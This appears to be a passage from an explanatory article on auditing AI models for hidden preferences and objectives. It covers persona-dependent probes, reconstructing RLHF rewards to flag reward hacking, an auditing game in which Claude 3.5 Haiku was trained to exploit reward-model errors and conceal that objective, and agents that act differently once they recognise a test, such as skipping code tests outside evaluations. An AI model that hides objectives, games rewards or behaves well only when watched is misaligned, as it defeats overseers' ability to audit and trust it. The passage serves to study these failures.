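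For Gemma, this is good evidence that the choice depends on a signal related to how the model values its options. It doesn't rule out an anti-rational agent, because the researchers set the sign of w so that higher scores correspond to the tasks Gemma picks. Several unrelated sets of weights also predicted Gemma's choices, so w isn't the model's only such signal. The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, so it may be detecting something broader than a preference between tasks.

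The signal changes with the *persona*, the character that the model is playing. As the default assistant, Gemma gave harmless tasks higher scores than harmful ones. When a prompt made it play an evil character, the order reversed. Adding and subtracting the same weights also controlled the choices of all six other personas tested. But the probe predicted the evil persona's utilities only weakly (correlation 0.24). In Qwen, a probe fitted to the default assistant was essentially uninformative about a version that further training had turned into a sadist.

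If the coding agent follows three rankings, it may have one scoring mechanism that gives different results in three roles. An observer who finds a scoring signal in one role needs to test it again in the other two.

### Recovering a known reward

Checking a method is easier when someone already knows the right answer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried to recover the reward used in RLHF by comparing a model before and after that training, as the Alignment Auditor does. They assume that

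R(x, y) = β log[π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt x,

where y is an answer and β measures how strongly training held the model to its old behaviour. An answer gets a high reward if training made it more likely. In practice, they train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set in which all the others come from the old model.

They then use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This splits the reward for each answer into a sum of contributions that a person can inspect. To find *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted, they look at answers already known to be hacked. They flag a feature if it adds to the reward for those answers and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

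The reconstructed reward correlated with the true one at 0.89 or higher. Models retrained on it did about as well as the originals, with win rates within two percentage points of 50%. The flagged features identified hacked answers with over 90% precision.

The method needs examples of the hacking it is meant to find. Its features belong to the reconstruction network, so they may not correspond to anything in the language model. Beigi and colleagues also accept that several rewards could explain the same change. The formula misses any preference that training left unchanged. If the coding agent shipped untested patches 70% of the time both before and after training, the ratio is 1 for every option, and the method finds no preference.

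### Searching for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted an objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked other researchers to find it. To plant the objective, they first trained Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in the *reward models* that score answers during RLHF. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors.

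After being trained to exploit 47 of the reward models' errors, the model also began to exploit the other five, and new ones described in news articles in the prompt. It did so less when the articles attributed the same preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians. Without the invented documents, training on the 47 errors produced much less of this behaviour. This is good evidence that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked, rather than only 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide this objective.

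Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its training data and its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and all three succeeded.

| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | Found the objective |
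| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | Found the objective |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 14 | Failed |

The key discovery was the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the main training collection. Teams 1 and 2 found them with sparse autoencoders. Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's private notes, let the model continue, and searched the data for the suspicious terms that came up. Team 4 worked for a combined total of over 70 hours, but found fewer than 15% of the related behaviours and couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd habit directly.

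### From planted objectives to ordinary ones

The three successes show that auditors can find an objective of this kind when they have the training data, but not how often the same methods would find one that arose in ordinary training. In this case the crucial facts were written in the training data, but an objective can also come from many small influences that no document mentions. Wang and colleagues argue that some preferences of current models are hard to explain by what training rewarded, such as their aversion to tedious tasks, which training often rewards them for doing. An auditor who searched the training data for a statement of that preference might find nothing.

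A model with a planted objective always has something to find, so the observer also has to try the method on models with nothing planted to learn how often it raises false alarms. Suppose the method finds 90% of planted objectives but also reports one in 20% of models that have none. If 10% of ordinary models have a similar objective that arose naturally, and the method works equally well on those, only a third of its reports are correct. If it finds just 30% of the natural objectives, finding nothing in a model lowers the chance that it has one from 10% to about 9%.

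More trials would help, but people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* makes this point, and adds that auditors differ in skill and that it is hard to recruit enough experts. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the planted-objective model so that others can test their methods on it. Many more such models, with weaker and less clearly stated objectives, would be useful.

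### When the system recognises a test

A system that recognises it is being tested can interfere with all of these checks. It can answer every question according to a ranking it adopts only for the test, and that ranking will then predict the held-back answers very well. It can run the code's tests in a practice repository but skip them in real work. It may ignore a promised reward that it would otherwise work for if it does not expect to receive it. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have recognised the prompts as research and say it is unclear how this would have affected the results.

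Internal signals are probably harder to fake, but the observer may still measure the wrong ones. If the agent plays a careful engineer whenever it notices a test, a probe fitted during tests captures that character's values. The sadistic version of Qwen shows that the fitted weights may be a poor guide to another character's values. Tests with planted objectives have a similar weakness, because a more capable system might hide its objective better than the one the teams examined. Marks and colleagues warn that writing the start of a model's notes for it may then stop working.

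The observer can check whether the agent behaves differently when evaluated by adding and removing signs of evaluation, such as a folder called "benchmark". If a coding agent runs the tests in 95% of jobs with the folder and 60% without it, only the 60% figure is a guide to its ordinary work. If the two figures match, either the agent doesn't react to being evaluated or it recognised both sets of jobs as evaluations. Replaying real jobs from the agent's log makes such recognition less likely, since those jobs contain what the agent normally sees.
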